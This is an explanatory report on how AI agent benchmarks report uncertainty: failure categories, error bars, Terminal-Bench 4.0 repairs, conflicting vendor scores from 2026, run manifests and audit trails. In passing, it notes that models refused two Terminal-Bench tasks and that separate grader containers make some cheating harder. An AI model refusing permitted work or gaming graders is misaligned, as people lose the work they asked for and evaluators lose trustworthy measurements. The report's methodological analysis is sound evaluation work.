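A confidence interval doesn't account for labeling mistakes. If 20 of the 25 failures belong in one category and 5 in another, a labeler that puts 12.5% of each group in the wrong category will report about 18 and 7 on average. Random mistakes of this kind make the categories look more equal than they are. Some of the 25 may also be correct attempts that the grader rejected, so a breakdown needs a category for those.

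### Fixed categories or new ones

Some of these difficulties are arguments against any fixed taxonomy. A list made in 2025 reflects the agents of 2025, and people who use it will tend to put a new kind of failure into the nearest old category. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a team of agents had to settle on a probability and anchored on the midpoint. The researchers found no clear match in MAST and chose mode 2.4 as the closest, describing it as agents that interpret the same target differently. In MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information, so a later count of mode 2.4 failures would mix the two kinds.

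On this view, developers should read their own agent's failures and create whatever categories help them fix it. HAL's researchers similarly wrote descriptions of the behavior they wanted to find in each benchmark. This approach is probably best for a team with one product, because the team doesn't need to compare its failures with anyone else's.

If every team invents its own failure categories, nobody can tell whether a new model stops too early less often than the last one did. The higher agreement on broad categories suggests a compromise in which a benchmark defines a few broad ones, adds an "other", and leaves the finer divisions to each team. Some failures, such as running out of steps or calling a tool that doesn't exist, can be classified without judgment, so a program can easily count them in every run.

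Publishing the trajectories along with the labels would answer much of the remaining objection, because anyone who disliked the categories could reclassify the same failures. HAL's researchers published their logs, and Liu used them to find the τ-bench attempts that had scored zero because the grader never ran, a cause that none of the classifications had included.

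## Who reports uncertainty at the end of 2026

As of late 2026, several leading leaderboards and evaluators put some kind of error bar on their agent scores. The papers that introduced the benchmarks usually reported one success rate from one run. Readers are now more likely to find an average of three or five attempts per task, followed by a "±" whose meaning is unclear.

The table shows reporting practice between June and December 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the number of times the company repeats each evaluation. The entries for Anthropic's models come from the blogs of two vendors, Digital Applied (2026) and Vellum. An empty cell means that the information is unknown, not that anyone refused to publish it.

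| | Attempts per task | Error bar | Confidence level | Results by task | Failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | | None in the rows copied in October | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | | | | Available for 129 entries | |
| OSWorld | | | | Some trajectories public | |
| WebArena | | | | Some trajectories public | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | ± | Unlabeled | | |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | ± for run-to-run variance | Unlabeled | Stored on Harbor Hub | Main error types named, not counted |
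| Epoch AI | Usually several | Standard error | About 68% | | |
| Artificial Analysis | 1, 3 or 5 | | | | |
| Scale AI | | ±, called a "range"; interval on SWE-Bench Pro | 95% on SWE-Bench Pro | | |
| METR | | Confidence interval | 95% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | Standard error | About 68% | | |

A leaderboard that published per-task results without error bars would be more useful to a statistician than one that published only overall scores with error bars, because anyone can calculate the missing intervals from the per-task results.

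Artificial Analysis mostly chooses sensible numbers of repeats for its tests. It asks models each of the 3,000 questions in a factual knowledge test once, and has them attempt each of 40 hard physics problems five times. The exception is AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that makes up 15% of the company's overall index but has only 91 tasks, each attempted once.

Epoch AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lists only the best combination of scaffold and model for each model version, so even an average score favors models that developers have tried in many scaffolds.

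### What an unlabeled bar hides

Suppose two agents score 80% and 84% on 500 tasks, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6 points. If a chart's error bars show one standard error either way, they run from 78.2% to 81.8% and from 82.4% to 85.6%. They don't overlap, so the second agent looks clearly better. With 95% intervals, the bars run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 80.8% to 87.2%, and they overlap.

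An error bar of one standard error either way is about half as wide as a 95% interval and contains the true value only about 68% of the time. If two agents are equally good and their scores are independent, such bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for 95% intervals. Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is therefore rather too cautious for comparing two agents, since a real difference can exist even when the intervals overlap slightly. A confidence interval for the difference between the two scores avoids both problems.

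*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes several organizations. Scale AI prints a "±" after its averages and calls it only a "range", although its SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard labels its intervals as 95%. Epoch AI's interactive chart identifies its bars as standard errors in only two views of the data. METR was the only evaluator the article found using 95% intervals, in its estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR labels them clearly but draws them so faintly that they are hard to see.

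Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The label gives no confidence level, and its wording suggests a narrow interval. If Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but kept the same set of problems, the error bars show only how much the score would vary across reruns of those problems.

The article also proposes drawing error bars that are solid across the 95% interval and fade out toward the 99.9% limit. Readers tend to treat values inside an ordinary error bar as possible and values outside it as impossible, and the fade would discourage this.

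### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench has shown error bars since its first leaderboard in 2025, where the only explanation was that they represented "statistical certainty". Entries for version 2.1 should include five attempts at each of 89 tasks. The top two are GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold with 83.4% ± 2.2 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 83.1% ± 2.0. These scores are consistent with 371 and 370 successes in 445 attempts, a difference of one.

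Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, mainly repairs version 3.0. Its developers used Anthropic's method for measuring infrastructure noise: they ran the tasks with plenty of spare memory, processing power and time, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach. The developers fixed 19 tasks that had faulty instructions, environments or graders. They removed eight others, leaving 66. Agents always solved two of the removed tasks, models refused to do two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

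They count a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. Five successes from one model would be weak evidence, because the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate goes down to 57%. Requiring them from many models is much stricter. If six models each had a 90% chance of success per attempt, all 30 attempts would succeed only about 4% of the time.

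The version number now tells users what to do with old results:

- A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means that agents face different tasks, instructions, tools or resources. Old attempts have to be rerun.
- A change in the second number means that only the grading is different, so saved attempts can be regraded.
- A change in the third number covers matters such as documentation, and old results remain valid.

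Regrading is possible because, since Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent and the grader have run in separate containers. The system saves the agent's output files and passes them to the grader, which also makes some kinds of cheating harder. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* already lists a version 4.1, with the same 66 tasks and updated graders. Regrading instead of rerunning saves a lot of money, since the 22 entries on the 4.0 leaderboard with a listed cost total about $80,000.

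Because the benchmark is repaired often, scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.8%. On version 4.0, in the same two scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%. The fixes and longer time limits may have produced Fable 5's 7-point lead, though a change in the models' effort settings could also have contributed. Repairs can also leave the ranking nearly unchanged. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

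The margins on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard still need a clearer label. According to a copy published by Snorkel AI, which sponsors the benchmark, they reflect run-to-run variance. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8% ± 3.1, which fits 214 successes in 330 attempts. The standard error of an average over these tasks couldn't be much more than √(0.648 × 0.352 / 330), or 2.6 points, so the 3.1 is probably something else, perhaps a 95% margin or the standard deviation of a single run.

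Either way, the "± 3.1" leaves out the error from having only 66 tasks. Including that error would give a 95% interval of about ±10 points, which covers the scores of the next four models. A paired comparison could separate some of them, but the "± 3.1" understates how uncertain the ranking is for other terminal work.

### The coding scores of September 2026

In one week around the start of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models, with scores on a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. (It is not the model DeepSWE-preview.) Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the announcements. The last column adds results from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard:

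| Model | DeepSWE, at launch | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% | 19.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% | 57.9% |

The DeepSWE launch scores rank Meta's model first for coding and Anthropic's clearly last. On Terminal-Bench, Meta's model comes last and Anthropic's is practically tied for first. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so this doesn't prove that any of the four DeepSWE scores is wrong. But as Marie points out, those scores didn't come from one controlled experiment. The companies tested their models in different setups, which they only partly disclosed.

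The comparison tables in the announcements also combined results from several sources. Google and Meta say in their notes that they took competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI repeated a row of four Terminal-Bench scores from Anthropic's table. In June, Anthropic had averaged Fable 5's results over five trials and, according to Digital Applied, copied competitors' scores from the competitors' own documents.

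Marie doesn't object to copying published scores. If the source is clear and the setups match, a published score may be fairer than a new test of a competitor's model in an unfamiliar scaffold. But a company can search for the best settings for its own model, give it the most time to reason, and then compare the result with older scores obtained without similar tuning.

Reported scores can differ widely even for the same model. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench page lists Opus 5 at 44.3% for "binary accuracy", a name that implies no partial credit. On AutomationBench, which tests work across several business apps, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%.

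The scoring rule might explain part of the AutomationBench gap. In Artificial Analysis' version, an agent gets partial credit for each objective it completes but scores zero on the whole task if it breaks a safeguard. A version that required every objective would give the same attempts lower scores. The scaffold, the tools, the budget and the version of the benchmark could also matter, and more runs wouldn't show which did.

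GPT-5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 varies with the setup. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 88.0% and the figure from Anthropic's setup as about 81%. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists 83.4% ± 2.2 in one scaffold and 78.2% ± 2.4 in another. The four scores span almost ten points, so neither of the leaderboard's margins is a good guide to what a user of GPT-5.5 should expect.

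### Small leads among the newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, eight days after Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59).

A rough calculation shows which leads on this index could be luck. It assumes that a model succeeds in 60% of attempts on every part, and that half of the variance comes from inconsistency between attempts at the same task. Without AA-Briefcase, whose rating isn't a success rate, the index then has a standard error of about 0.6 points for performance on these exact tasks and 1.2 points for performance on similar ones. The 95% margin on the gap between two models is about 1.6 or 3.4 points respectively, before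 any reduction from pairing their results by task. Gemini's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, but GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is probably too large to be luck.

Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. Each model attempted each of the 66 tasks three times, so these scores match 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198 attempts, a difference of six between first and third.

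OpenAI also promoted GPT-6.2 Astra by comparing scores. It put the model 9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the results Anthropic published on that benchmark in September. If OpenAI's scores are about as uncertain, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points when the two models' results aren't paired by task, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 more than doubled Fable 5's score, from 24.7% to 52.6%, is much better supported.

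OpenAI also reported a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. It noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Such disclosures are useful because an error bar would not show that the two models were scored on different sets of tasks.

### Run manifests

A run manifest is a small file that the scaffold writes automatically at the end of a run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi published a template for one that records the exact version of the benchmark and grader, the scaffold and its limits, the model's provider and settings, the attempts per task, the date, the cost, and the number of failures of each kind. They also wrote patches of about 30 lines each that add the manifest to two existing scaffolds.

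They prefer software to stricter peer review because the benchmark papers they audited omitted many details but misstated none. The researchers may not have thought to write those details down. Some also matter more than researchers might expect. A provider can switch a model's name to a newer version without notice, which is why the template includes the date. The choice of API can matter too. Epoch AI cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and a widely used standard one.

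Leaderboard operators could ask for a manifest with each score without waiting for AI companies to agree on a standard. They could check the file, show which details are missing, and group entries that share a benchmark version and scaffold. Companies may not want to reveal their prompts, but the template needs only a hash of the prompt, a short code calculated from its text. Matching hashes show that two runs used the same prompt without disclosing it.

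Moghadasi and Ghaderi admit that voluntary standards have a mixed record in machine learning. Their checking program also catches only missing entries and entries of the wrong type, so a nonsensical temperature of 999 would pass. A complete manifest can still describe a bad experiment. The template also gives only a total for each kind of failure, although their own audit required researchers to link failures to tasks. Adding the result of every attempt would fix this and let readers calculate error bars themselves.

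### Audit trails and official guidance

Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard. It would describe how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains.

Companies already know about some of these problems. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a note about evidence of memorization attached to its SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Both still published the scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test and GPT-5.4 68.5%, but nobody outside the company can check the test.

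One objection is that expert review takes many hours, which small research groups may not be able to afford. Another is that publishing a test's hidden requirements makes it easier to train a model to pass. Developers could limit this risk by publishing which tasks are faulty and keeping the details private, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

Ganhotra wants a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks, and that score also needs its own interval. If OpenAI's researchers were right that 200 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, removing them would leave 531 tasks and make the interval about 17% wider for the same success rate. The wider interval is worth accepting to remove a large systematic error. But the auditors should choose the subset before they see the scores, or a company could pick whichever version favors its model.

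Official bodies have also issued guidance, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance covers benchmark evaluation and statistical models. Guidance can define good practice, but leaderboard operators can enforce it more directly by declining to list scores submitted without the necessary information.
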